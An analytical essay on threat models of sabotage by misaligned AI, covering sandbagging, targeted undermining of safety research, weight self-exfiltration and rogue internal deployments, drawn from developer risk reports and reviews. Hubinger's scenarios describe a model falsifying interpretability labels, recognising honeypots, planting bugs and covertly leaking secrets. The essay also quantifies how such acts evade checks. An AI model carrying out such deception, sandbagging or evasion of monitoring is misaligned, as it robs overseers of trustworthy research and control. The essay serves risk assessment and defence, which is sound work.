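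The strongest reason for ranking exfiltration higher is that nobody can reliably reverse it. A company knows where its own datacentre is and, as Shlegeris points out, can shut it down or even destroy it, although this would be expensive. It may never find every copy of weights that have left. If staff discovered each on its second day, an internal deployment could therefore do less lasting damage than an exfiltration. Greenblatt's order is more convincing when an internal deployment stays hidden, because it can keep using the company's resources.

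His priorities also depend on how long the developer would be willing to pause its work to reduce misalignment risk. The table shows where three of these priorities fall in each case. "Useful work" means getting safety research and other valuable work from AI systems without sabotage.

| Willingness to pause | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less than six months | Useful work | Rogue internal deployments | Self-exfiltration |
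| About six months | Rogue internal deployments | Useful work | Self-exfiltration |
| More than five years | Rogue internal deployments | Self-exfiltration | Useful work |

Greenblatt is tentative about the last row. He moves exfiltration up because an escaped copy could make a pause unworkable. The company can stop training and running its own copies, but the escaped copy can keep operating, and a rival or a government might help it. If the company would never have paused for long, the escape removes an option it was not going to use.

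Internal deployments rank above exfiltration in all three rows. They fall behind useful work in the first row because Greenblatt thinks a developer with so little will to act might be unable to prevent them, but they could still do as much harm. Priorities can therefore change while the severity of every threat stays the same, and a developer that reads the first row as a ranking of severity would underestimate internal deployments.

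The pauses that developers announced in 2026, such as OpenAI's 11 days and Anthropic's minimum of six weeks, were much shorter than six months. They are only weak evidence for placing either company in the first row, because neither had announced the loss of a model's weights, and a company that knew a copy had escaped might be willing to stop for much longer.

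## Is sabotage of research one act or thousands?

Sabotaged research is harder to identify than the loss of a model's weights, because the only sign of it may be a disappointing result. Since its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic has listed two routes to sabotaged safety research: diffuse sandbagging, which is spread thinly over much of the work, and targeted undermining, which affects a few well-chosen pieces.

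Greenblatt thinks sabotage mostly takes many bad actions. If so, targeted undermining is a minor exception, unless ordinary changes in how a company works can turn one kind of sabotage into the other.

### How the two kinds work

A sandbagging model needs little skill, because it only has to take easy opportunities to look inept. Anthropic's examples include writing buggy or needlessly slow code, reporting fake data, pursuing unpromising ideas and giving wrong answers to small questions, such as what is causing a bug. Doing significant damage is harder, because the model has to fail very often without failing much more frequently or severely on safety work than staff would expect from its record in other fields. If it fixes product code quickly and safety code slowly, staff may become suspicious.

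Anthropic therefore thinks that the harm and the chance of detection rise together. Rare, mild sandbagging might go unnoticed but would do little harm, while researchers would very likely notice frequent, severe sandbagging because they pay close attention to the quality of the model's work. This is convincing for familiar tasks but less so for research on a new question, where nobody knows how long a competent attempt should take.

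Training also works against sandbagging to some extent. Anthropic trains its models on a wide range of coding and machine-learning tasks with checkable results, so a model that held back on those tasks would earn less reward. Anthropic expects some of this effect to carry over to safety experiments, and its models have improved on safety-related tests in much the same pattern as on general ability tests. It still considers this a weak safeguard, partly because it doesn't currently train models directly on safety tasks.

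In targeted undermining, the model has to choose the right target. It might plant a damaging bug, or tamper with a small set of experiments so that they point to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic thinks the most likely targets are the highest-stakes experiments among those where staff have some reason to trust the model's contribution. The model might also try to persuade staff that an odd result is normal and not worth investigating. Each of these acts would look fairly clearly misaligned to anyone who saw it directly, but there are so few that people could miss them all.

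Anthropic rates monitoring as a moderate defence against targeted undermining and a weak one against sandbagging, which is so simple that a model might do it without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. It rates its own limited trust in the model's work as a moderate defence against sandbagging and a weak one against targeted undermining. A researcher who double-checks everything will correct a bad result without needing to know why it was bad. But a saboteur that needs to change only a few results can look for the ones people are least likely to double-check.

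Anthropic also treated sandbagging separately in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that summarises the report, Anthropic argues that a model causing reversible harm would probably try several times, that monitors would probably detect at least one attempt, and that staff would then limit the damage. Anthropic excludes diffuse sandbagging from this argument. It says sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company could catch it, but concedes that it is inherently hard to detect. The exclusion makes sense because a reviewer who finds one badly run experiment usually can't tell from it that a model is sandbagging.

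The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that Anthropic would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time. He is more doubtful about a model that underperforms because it lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some degree, though probably not enough to be a serious problem yet. Such a model has no plan to discover, and it falls outside the usual definition of sandbagging, which requires deliberate underperformance.

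### The same decision in three setups

Imagine a company deciding whether to adopt a new method for detecting deception in its models. The method doesn't work, and the AI system running the experiments has the goal of getting the company to adopt it anyway.

In the first setup, the company runs 20 experiments, each with its own code and checked by a different person. It adopts the method if at least 11 experiments favour it. If an honest experiment always shows that the method fails, the system has to falsify 11 results. In the second setup, all 20 experiments use the same scoring script, which only one person reviews. In the third, the company relies on one automated evaluation that nobody repeats. Suppose each falsified result or script change has an independent 20% chance of being exposed.

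| Setup | Harmful acts needed | Chance that none comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate experiments, each with its own check | 11 | 9% |
| 20 experiments that share a scoring script | 1 | 80% |
| One automated evaluation that nobody repeats | 1 | 80% |

The 9% estimate (0.8^11) is probably too high, because someone who repeats an experiment should be more likely to spot a reversed result than someone who only reads the log. If each check had a 50% chance of exposing a false result, all 11 false results would go undetected about once in 2,000 attempts.

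The company in the second setup runs 20 experiments but is no better protected than if it had run one. It may even be worse off, because 20 matching results will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

Now suppose the method works and the system's goal is to get the company to reject it. Without sandbagging, each experiment detects the benefit 80% of the time. With 20 separate experiments, the company would wrongly reject the method only 0.3% of the time. If the system sandbags enough to raise the failure rate in every experiment from 20% to 40%, the chance of a wrong rejection rises to 24%. To raise that chance to 50%, it would have to push the failure rate to about 48%, which staff who know the usual rate might well notice. Replication therefore makes sandbagging a poor way to reverse a conclusion, though the system can still waste a lot of time.

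With a single evaluation, the system only has to do badly once. An honest attempt would fail a fifth of the time, so a saboteur that always fails is only five times as likely to produce a failure. If the company had put the chance of bad intent at 1%, the failure should raise that to about 5%. The system has reached its goal in one act that proves almost nothing about its intent. It is hard to say whether this is sandbagging or targeted undermining, because the act is as simple and deniable as sandbagging but as decisive as targeted undermining.

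#### When copies of the model repeat the work

Repeating an experiment with more copies of the same model helps only if the copies don't all make the same false report. Suppose a company accepts a result only when five copies agree on it, and each copy independently gives the planned false report 90% of the time. All five would give it 59% of the time. If the company replaced one copy with a person or an unrelated model that has no part in the plan, the saboteur would also have to deceive that checker.

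Copies that all tend to do poor safety work can sandbag without communicating, but copies that have to report the same invented measurement need some way to agree on it. Anthropic points out that its models' main ways of passing on a complex plan, such as editing code or sending internal messages, leave text that monitors or employees may read. The need to coordinate therefore protects the company better against targeted undermining of replicated work than against sandbagging.

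### How much did Anthropic rely on Mythos Preview?

In its April 2026 assessment, Anthropic said that it did not trust Claude to work reliably in any critical part of its research and development without safeguards such as human review, validation of important results and automated bug detection. The company set up these checks to catch innocent errors, but they also catch deliberate ones. Its most important work is therefore closer to the first setup than to the third.

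Anthropic judged that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to lead the company to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about a whole project if that project is the main priority of at least one staff member. It also judged that sandbagging on such a project would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard correctly.

A fourfold delay could still be serious. Suppose a company needs a safeguard before it trains its next model in six months, and building it should take two months. If sandbagging stretches the work to eight months, the safeguard arrives two months late unless the company postpones the training. The harm comes from slowing safety work while other work continues at its normal speed, even though nobody has drawn a false conclusion and every version of the code may have looked like an honest attempt.

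The estimate is also a judgement, and it applies only to projects that somebody prioritizes. Side projects get less attention, and Anthropic says that people review only some of its research code. If a small side experiment later became the basis for a major decision, its early work would have had less protection than the decision needs.

In *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident in its conclusions because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is some evidence against blatant sabotage but little evidence against sandbagging, which would not normally cause an incident.

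Anthropic expects its limited trust in its models to protect it less as they become more reliable. Users have to check everything from a model that gets one result in five wrong, but they will probably check much less if it gets only one in 500 wrong. A saboteur could then do more damage with a single false result. Greater reliability therefore makes targeted undermining more rewarding, but it also makes sandbagging easier to recognise, because sandbagging stands out more against a low error rate.

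In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing the models' work. It called such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, much like senior staff. In April it kept the first description but said only that sabotage would be more likely in the second case. In both versions, the two extremes differ in both the models' ability and the amount of review, so they don't show how much of the difference in risk comes from review.

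### Hubinger's scenarios of catastrophic sabotage

An earlier account combines the two kinds of sabotage. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher giving his own views, imagines a company called MAGMA that uses a model to run safety experiments, including tests of the model itself. Staff approve each action in advance but have no other protection against sabotage. The model has acquired a misaligned goal and tries to pass it on to its successors.

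One of its jobs is automated interpretability, in which a model labels what the parts of a neural network represent. It gives a false label to any part it finds that is connected with its own deception. It also writes honeypots, tests that tempt a model to misbehave, so that it will recognise them if it has to take them. It sometimes adds bugs that make alignment experiments look more successful than they were. MAGMA finds some of these bugs and takes them for ordinary mistakes. The model also plants harmless code that looks suspicious, so that staff get used to false alarms.

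These acts are numerous and deniable, as in sandbagging, but they all support one false conclusion, as in targeted undermining. MAGMA runs the labelling several times and has the model check the results, but the model recognises its own work and reports no problems. This is close to the setup with the shared scoring script, because every repetition depends on the same model.

Hubinger thinks the model would need to plan, understand its situation, avoid suspicion and follow its plan consistently across many separate copies. The copies could coordinate by sending messages or by already knowing what the others would do. He had in mind models of roughly human ability, substantially beyond those of 2024. A model that merely sandbagged would need these abilities much less.

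In his second scenario, MAGMA's model works as an assistant throughout the US government, where MAGMA doesn't monitor it. The model deliberately does poor work on certain tasks and tells an employee that it can't finish them without secret information. Once it has the information, the model hides it in a message to a colleague's copy, which has internet access. That copy posts the secret where copies outside the government are likely to look. The sandbagging is only a way to get access, and the plan ends in an irreversible leak. The plan might take only a handful of actions, each approved by an employee who didn't understand it and thought it was routine.

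Hubinger also describes a war game for testing whether a model could carry out sabotage on this scale. To win, the model has to convince the researchers that a misaligned model is safe to deploy, or get weights or critical secrets out of the company. Making experiments fail isn't enough. The game therefore leaves out the slow waste of effort that Anthropic lists as its first pathway, and a model could lose it and still be able to make a year of safety research much less useful.

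Recent experiments provide evidence that models will carry out some of the individual acts in his first scenario. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested frontier models as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes situations. Some covertly changed code, and some mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These are case studies from experimental scenarios, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own agents would do the same. But they are a reason to doubt that routine labelling is safe to hand over to models.

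### Does automation make sabotage more concentrated?

Since Anthropic's April assessment, its models have taken on more of the research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, staff were heavily using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding and other agentic work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic reported the figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so the measurement itself relies on their judgement.

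Other measures suggest a slower change. According to a report carried by Webull, Anthropic considers its AI research significantly faster because of AI help, but not yet twice as fast. The company has become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. Scores on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers have not risen with every new model. According to thezvi, the scores were 62.8% for Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5.

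To know how its exposure to sabotage is changing, a company needs to measure the share of its important decisions that depend on unchecked AI work, rather than the share of research that AI leads. Exposure could be low if a model led 26% of the research but people carefully reviewed all of it, and high if a model led only 5% but made the final decision on whether the next model was safe. In its September system card, Anthropic attributed its higher estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the increase is not evidence that its research has become easier to sabotage.

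Automation can make both diffuse and concentrated sabotage easier. Suppose a team produces 100 results a month and checks them all. It then hands most of the work to AI agents and produces 1,000, but its staff still have time to check only 100. The other 900 give a sandbagging model many more chances to do poor work that nobody examines, which makes diffuse sabotage easier. If one of those 900 is the only basis for a decision, a single false result could be enough to sabotage that decision, which makes concentrated sabotage easier too.

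The outcome depends on what the company does with the extra capacity. It could use some of it to repeat important experiments with separately written code and an unrelated model. This would take far less effort than when people did all the work, and a saboteur would need more acts to change a decision. If the company uses all the capacity to run more experiments, it gets more results, but each one is less protected against sabotage.

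### Are critical outputs easy to identify?

A team that can check only 100 of 1,000 results needs to know which 100 matter. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt expects developers to identify critical outputs fairly easily. If he is right, automation is much less worrying, because the company could tolerate errors in all 900 unchecked results.

He also mentions a second possible exception, highly sensitive operations where time is extremely short, such as fighting a war with AI-controlled robots or carrying out cyberattacks in real time. An AI system might be able to sabotage such an operation with one bad decision, and nobody could review that decision before it took effect. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that developers won't use AI this way, and he expects such operations to be a small fraction of AI use in any case. They are also easy to recognise in advance, because people know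 when they are handing over a decision they won't have time to check.

Critical research can be as hard to recognise in advance as the old login check that half a company's systems depend on. Hubinger's list of work that needs rigorous human oversight includes data labelling, generating feedback for other models and automated interpretability, when important safety decisions will depend on the results. These are routine, high-volume jobs. An agent might produce a batch of labels in March that three safety evaluations have used by September, and no one reviewing the labels in March could have known that they would be used this way.

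Hubinger's proposal would also be expensive. He would bar staff from using a model capable of catastrophic sabotage in their daily work until the company had made a strong case that this was safe. One commenter called the restrictions "wildly unaffordable" and suggested treating the model more like an outside contractor. Another replied that requiring a safety case before substantial internal use was not clearly unaffordable, and that the company should imagine contractors with a 25% chance of all being foreign spies. The first commenter also proposed a standard for success: a model should be unlikely to complete a problematic amount of sabotage before the company gets 20 to 1 evidence that the sabotage is deliberate. Reaching that standard would take 62 of the suspicious bugs from the earlier example, each 1.05 times as likely if the model is a saboteur. A company that settles an important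 question on one result may never gather that much evidence.

A company can make Greenblatt's claim closer to true by checking research results once a decision depends on them. Before adopting a safety method, for example, staff can list and check every result behind that decision. Suppose agents ran 2,000 experiments in the past quarter, and the decision depends on 15 of them and two sets of labels. Staff can check those 17 items, but only if the company has recorded which results and labels went into which experiments. Otherwise they would have to search through all 2,000. This approach also needs time between the research and the decision, which a time-critical operation lacks.

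Working backwards from a decision only covers work that led to one. If a model sabotages the first test of a promising method, the company may drop the method, and there will be no later decision to prompt a review. The same is true if the model never suggests the method. Anthropic expects its monitoring to be less effective when a model proposes hypotheses or interprets results than in other parts of research. To find good methods that a model sabotaged, the company would have to retest a random sample of rejected methods, preferably using people or an unrelated model. Retesting would probably catch a model that often sabotaged good methods, but it could easily miss one that did so only once.

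## How should a list of threats record the setup it assumes?

Sabotaging a decision about a safety method might take one false result or eleven, depending on how a company repeats its experiments. If a list of threats contains only the words "research sabotage", readers can't tell which number to expect. Anthropic has published several versions of its list since October 2025, and comparing them can show how much a reader can learn about the setup behind each entry.

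### From nine pathways to six and back to eight

Anthropic (2025) listed nine pathways in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). Anthropic later listed eight pathways in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, six for Mythos Preview in April, and eight in its August risk report.

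| Pathway | Frequency, complexity | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High, low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code backdoors for later models | Low, high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate, moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
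| Leaks that sabotage the developer | Low, low | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self-exfiltration | Low, high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate, high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High, moderate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The frequency and complexity ratings come from the October and February reports, which agree on all eight pathways that appear in both. Frequency is close to the number of actions, which separates concentrated threats from diffuse ones. But complexity doesn't measure how incriminating an action is. Leaks and sandbagging both have low complexity, yet posting a company's secrets online is far more incriminating than writing slow code. So the two ratings are not enough to place an entry on the spectrum.

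In the leaks pathway, a model would post Anthropic's internal documents, code or technical methods on the open internet, and the company would lose its competitive advantage. Anthropic counted this as a contribution to catastrophe only because it assumed that its own work makes AI safer on balance. It considered leaks the hardest pathway to rule out for Opus 4 and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

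Anthropic probably removed leaks from the list because a leak would do little damage, in which case the entry can stay out whatever its agents have access to. But it may have removed them because safeguards had improved, with staff approving agents' commands more consistently. In that case, the entry should return as soon as staff stop doing so. In October, most technical employees had broad enough access to collect a great deal of sensitive information, and could run Claude agents with similar access.

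Anthropic tested Opus 4 by letting it find documents that appeared to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It leaked nothing in 110 runs across 11 scenarios. This suggests that the model doesn't leak often in such scenarios, but it doesn't rule out rare leaks, since a model that leaked once in every 1,000 such runs would pass the same test about 90% of the time.

The entry also covered two routes: a model could leak information slowly or release a large batch at once. Anthropic investigates any leak it detects, and it thought this would help against the slow leak but not the batch release. "Low frequency" described only the batch release, which might take a single action, because a slow leak takes many.

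The two pathways missing from the April list are sabotaging other AI developers' research and sabotaging government decisions. A model can do either only if the organisation in question uses it. The six remaining pathways all concern what a model could do inside Anthropic, so the most likely explanation is that Anthropic shortened the list to fit a narrower deployment.

Anthropic seems to have been considering at least one of the two again by the time it wrote its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. In a change log for the card, it describes safeguards that apply when people use Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, including one that switches to an Opus model. It labels these safeguards "Limited Deployments", the name it had earlier given to a reason to worry less about sabotage at other developers. It revised its description of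 the safeguards after first publishing the card, so the setup behind an entry can change while its name stays the same.

### Sabotage inside other organisations

Anthropic believes that, apart from use at frontier AI developers, most of the risk comes from use in governments. In this pathway, a model that helps decide which information and ideas reach important officials uses that position to steer government action towards its own interests. Anthropic rates the frequency as high because the model would have to choose strategically what to show people across many interactions, without anyone noticing the slant.

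That rating depends on how officials get their information. If a hundred advisers each question a copy of the model before a decision, the model would have to mislead many of them, and they might compare answers. If the ministry instead has one agent write the only summary that the minister reads, one slanted summary could be enough. In either setup, leaving out an awkward study would be weak evidence of intent, because an honest model might also have done so.

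Anthropic's own wording shifted from how many officials use the model to how well placed they are. In October it argued that governments' caution about new technology would prevent the "extremely widespread" adoption that the pathway needed. In February it argued that this caution would probably prevent "high-leverage" adoption. A government could reach high-leverage adoption with very few deployments, but Anthropic still rated the frequency as high.

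Anthropic did lower its confidence in the safeguards between the two reports. It downgraded governments' restricted use of its models from a strong mitigating factor to a moderate one, and monitoring from moderate to weak. Anthropic can see much less of what its models do in other organisations than in its own. It says this limited view also makes it harder to test a model under realistic government conditions, and so to find a backdoor an adversary had planted for use there.

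The entry for other AI developers is even harder to classify because it repeats most of the earlier pathways inside a different company. Anthropic presumably gave its frequency as "varied" because no single frequency fits both a theft of weights and a year of poor research.

In October, Anthropic expected competing developers to use Claude mostly for testing or small-scale casual work. By February, it expected substantial use of Opus 4.6 at major technology companies, including some other frontier developers. Its terms of service forbid customers to build competing frontier models with Claude. Anthropic thinks these terms probably prevent large, long-running deployments for that purpose, although privacy protections limit its ability to enforce them.

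Customers who use Claude through the API can connect it to any powerful tools they like, and Anthropic acknowledges that they won't always tell the company or the model what those tools can do. Anthropic therefore has to assume much of the setup for these two pathways. In August it argued that outside use carries less risk because it is probably smaller in volume and more cautious. That may be true on average, but a single ministry that places unusual trust in Claude could still be an important exception.

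### Assumptions in a separate table

Anthropic writes down many of the conditions its argument depends on. The February report ends with a table of claims, each paired with an event that would cast doubt on it. For example, Anthropic would reconsider if it deployed a new model where one of the pathways clearly applied but fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of the model's behaviour. It would also reconsider if a model did nearly all the important work in a critical safety function and no human expert routinely reviewed that work in depth. Other events concern the model itself, such as a score above 60% on the SHADE-Arena tests of hidden side tasks.

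Keeping these conditions in one place avoids repetition, because a loss of monitoring would affect nearly every pathway. But readers learn only when Anthropic should revisit its argument, not which entries would change or in which direction.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found a gap in this table. The table included Anthropic's claim that no major government relies on a Claude model heavily enough for it to influence high-stakes decisions, but it had no equivalent claim about other AI developers. METR asked for one because the case against the pathway involving other developers would be much weaker if one of them used Claude at scale with less thorough safeguards. The omission would have been easy to notice if each pathway had its own field for assumed use.

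METR otherwise accepted Anthropic's choice of pathways. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that low risk across the nine pathways would indicate low sabotage risk overall, and in 2026 it made the same judgement about the eight. Both judgements can be correct if leaks contribute little to catastrophic risk, but together they suggest that METR's agreement is not a precise test of which entries a list needs.

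It mostly criticized the arguments within the entries. In 2025 it considered the reasoning sufficient for every pathway. In 2026 it found significant problems with the reasoning on diffuse sandbagging, data poisoning and government decisions, though it still mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions on all three.

Lawmakers and regulators have also begun to ask for some of this context. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats a model's affordances, such as its access to tools, as a source of risk that signatories should consider. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Neither prescribes a format that puts the assumed access beside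 each threat.

### What a label without a setup leaves out

Suppose a company borrows the entry "exfiltration: concentrated" from another developer's list. Its security team reasonably installs an alarm for large transfers and has someone on call to respond within minutes. But the company's network allows only small transfers, so any theft of weights would take months. The team needs a running total of outgoing data and someone to review it every day, but the borrowed label doesn't indicate this.

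The label can also become wrong within one company when the setup changes. Suppose the security team wrote "diffuse" when agents had no access to the weights, and a research team later gives some agents access for an interpretability project. The researchers have no reason to check the list of threats, and it wouldn't mention access to weights if they did. The entry could stay wrong until the next scheduled review.

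Staff can also compare a written setup with what their systems are doing. According to the outline in thezvi's review, Anthropic's August report includes a case in which agents ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources. If an entry records the assumption that "all agents with this access are monitored", staff can see at once from a case like this that the entry no longer applies to every deployment. If the entry contains only a label, they have to remember why the label seemed right before they can tell whether it still applies.

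### Two sample entries

The two entries below illustrate what a fuller record could contain, but they are not an established standard. The first uses the imaginary model with 2 terabytes of weights, and the second uses the company that runs 20 experiments before deciding whether to adopt a safety method.

| Field | Exfiltration | Research sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Route** | The agent copies the model's weights to an outside server | The agent does poor work so that the company rejects a method that works |
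| **Assumed access** | It can read the weights and has an open connection of 10 gigabits a second, and nobody has to approve transfers | It runs all 20 experiments, each with separate code and a different person checking it |
| **Actions needed** | A few commands | About six failed experiments beyond the four expected from honest work |
| **Time to harm** | About 27 minutes | Three months, when the company makes its decision |
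| **Reversibility** | Nobody can reliably undo it once the copy is complete | Staff can repeat the experiments before the decision, but can't recover the lost time |
| **Incrimination** | Strong for each action | Weak for each failure, stronger for the pattern |
| **Position** | Concentrated | Towards the diffuse end |
| **Change that would reclassify it** | With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day and daily checks, it would take 200 blatant actions | If the decision depended on one experiment, it would take one failure that proves little |

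The figure of six failures comes from the company's rule that at least 11 of the 20 experiments must favour the method. Ten failures are therefore enough for a rejection. Four would be expected anyway, because honest experiments fail 20% of the time, which leaves six.

In both entries, the setup change in the last field would alter the number of actions but leave each one about as incriminating, so neither threat would move all the way to the opposite end of the spectrum. Naming the property that would change is therefore more useful than writing "would become diffuse" or "would become concentrated". The right response depends on these properties, since a company facing 200 blatant actions needs someone to look at the traffic, while one facing a single deniable failure needs to repeat the experiment.

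Each entry describes one route, but a system might find an easier one. In the second setup, falsifying the 20 results might be quicker than doing poor work on them, although it would be more incriminating. Staff should therefore record the easiest route they know of, and add another entry if a second route calls for a different response. They also need to date each entry and name someone who will be told when the assumed access changes. Otherwise, the research team in the earlier example could grant access to the weights without anyone updating the entry.

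The sample has no field for what the system would lose if caught. That potential loss affects which route a system would prefer, but not how many steps a given route takes. A company could add the field if it knew the loss was about to change, for instance because it planned to retire the model.

### The case for keeping the list fixed

A developer that rewrites its list for every setup makes it harder for outsiders to follow changes in risk. For example, Anthropic's August list has the same eight pathways as February's, so readers comparing those two reports can rule out extra entries as the cause of the higher risk estimate that Axios reported. This is harder to rule out when comparing August with April, because April's list had only six pathways.

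Even a small inconsistency can mislead someone following the series. The executive summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the correction in the change log. Before then, anyone comparing only the summaries would have seen a rise in risk that Anthropic had not intended to report.

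Fixed lists also help with accountability, because a developer that can freely redraw its list could leave out the threat it is worst at preventing. Leaks were the least well mitigated threat on Anthropic's list in October and were gone from it by February. Anthropic probably had a good reason, since it had already said that leaks would contribute much less to catastrophe than the more direct pathways. But an outsider would see the same sequence if a developer had removed an entry because it was embarrassing, so a list should keep its retired entries and give the reason for each removal.

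Stable names and numbers would help too. "Pathway 5" meant leaks in October and self-exfiltration in February. METR's two reviews both contain a verdict on pathway 5, and a reader who compared them would be comparing different threats.

Outside reviewers also have limited time. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and promised to review it again if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's broader February risk report in May, it covered only the section on automated research and development. The August report is 186 pages long. thezvi had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He also observed that they are one more long document to read every few months. A separate analysis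 for every setup would make them much longer.

### Do the setups multiply without end?

A company that tried to describe every possible setup would soon have an unmanageable list. Ten yes-or-no deployment details that might matter, such as whether an agent can read the weights and whether someone reviews its code, give 1,024 possible setups (2^10). With eight pathways, the list would have 8,192 entries, most of them for setups that no one intends to use.

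The company could describe the setup it actually has and record only the details that would change an entry, since most would not. For the theft of weights, whether an agent can read the weights matters a great deal, but which programming language it writes in matters little. If each of the eight pathways has three details that matter, the company has 24 conditions to watch, which a small team could manage.

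This works less well when two details matter only in combination. An agent that gains either read access to the weights or an open connection would still find it difficult to steal them, but an agent with both could do so easily. A team that considered one change at a time could conclude that neither was important, and two departments might then make one change each. The team should therefore check pairs as well. With ten details, each pathway would need 55 checks (10 single details and 45 pairs), far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. The finished entry could still contain a single line such as "read access to the weights together with an open connection".

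Staff also have to know which details matter before they can record them. Before the Hugging Face break-in, few people would have thought that agents could organise an attack through a service for installing software packages, so a condition that named particular tools would have left it out. A broader condition, such as "any shared service in which one agent can leave text for another", would have covered it and any such service installed later. Broad conditions produce more false alarms, since agents share many services for ordinary reasons, but they depend less on staff foreseeing the exact route of an attack.

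Any team will miss some details, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its list is complete. In October it said that the space of such risks was not deeply understood, but argued that its pathways were "sufficiently representative" for a strong case against each of them to give reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall. In February it said that the listed pathways, together with others with similar risk factors and mitigations, account for the vast majority of the relevant risk. In August it treated harm through unlisted pathways as a separate part of the total risk and argued that this part was low, largely because it had thought carefully about the possibilities and could find no others.

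The claim that the pathways are representative is a sensible answer to the worry that there are endless setups to list. A company doesn't need a separate entry for every file an agent might tamper with if the same review would catch all of them. METR agreed that the pathways are adequate, which gives the claim some independent support.

But the claim is about threats that similar mitigations would stop, and whether a mitigation is in place depends on the setup. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitors didn't cover every deployment. An agent could tamper with research through a monitored coding tool or in an unmonitored evaluation, and both would have the same pathway name. The argument that monitoring would catch the first doesn't apply to the second, so the entry has to specify which deployments it refers to.
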